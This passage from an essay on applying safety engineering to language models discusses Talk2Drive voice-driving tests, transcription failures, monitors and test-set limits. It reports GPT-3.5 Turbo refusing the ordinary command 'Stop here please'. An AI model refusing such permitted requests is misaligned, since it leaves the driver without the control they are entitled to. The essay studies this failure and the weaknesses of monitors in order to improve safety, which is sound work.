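At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres during even the shortest average delay. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be faster. But transcription alone took at least 1.2 seconds on average, so a faster language model would not be enough for urgent commands. A three-second delay matters much less if the driver is only asking for a gentler ride.

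Agreement with the rules does not show that a choice was accurate. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models chose to change to the left lane. Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. When the driver asked to slow down and move right, the transcriber in the Claude version returned nothing, and the system chose to move left. In another run, the transcriber reduced a request to wait for an oncoming vehicle to the word "you", and the system still chose to stop. Some correct choices may therefore have come from the description of the scene in the model's instructions rather than from what the driver said.

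Thirty commands are enough to show that such failures can happen, which was the aim, but too few to show how often they do. Feakins and colleagues' safety argument is also incomplete. It covers only delayed steering, and they could not say how a safety monitor for the language model would work.

### Which parts carry over

York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the principles of safety engineering apply to these models too. They object to safety cases that rest mainly on tests of a finished model. Aircraft are safe, they point out, because engineers reduced the risks throughout design, not just because test flights did not end in crashes. They want developers of the most capable models to identify hazards early, consider the setting in which people will use the model, and keep collecting evidence until the model goes out of use.

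The Talk2Drive results support this view. Testing the language model with perfect transcripts would have missed the lane change that followed an empty transcript, so integration testing is as necessary here as it is for the stop-sign detector. Engineers could also fix that fault with an ordinary check that rejects empty transcripts.

The monitors carry over less well. A carmaker that buys a closed model usually has no access to its training data or internal values, so it cannot use them to judge whether an input is familiar. Even a perfect monitor for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have prevented the refusal to stop, because "Stop here please" is an ordinary sentence.

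Fixed test sets have a similar weakness. A model that refuses none of 30 test commands could still refuse up to about 10% of similar commands in use, and this limit doesn't apply to other kinds of command. Retraining the model on driving commands might help, but Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects.

The best remedy is probably to narrow the model's task. The carmaker could allow only a short list of actions, use ordinary software to check that each is safe at that moment, and let a simple detector for the word "stop" bypass the language model. The erroneous behaviour log could then cover a manageable set of errors, such as producing no valid action or changing to the wrong lane. The software could block a move into an occupied lane, but it would not detect a move into a lane the driver had not asked for.

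This remedy does not suit a clinical assistant that answers questions in free text, one of the uses that *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) mentions. Engineers cannot list every harmful answer it might give. A clinician may have to check each answer before a patient acts on it, and the safety case would then depend on the clinician as much as Paige's depends on the pathologist.
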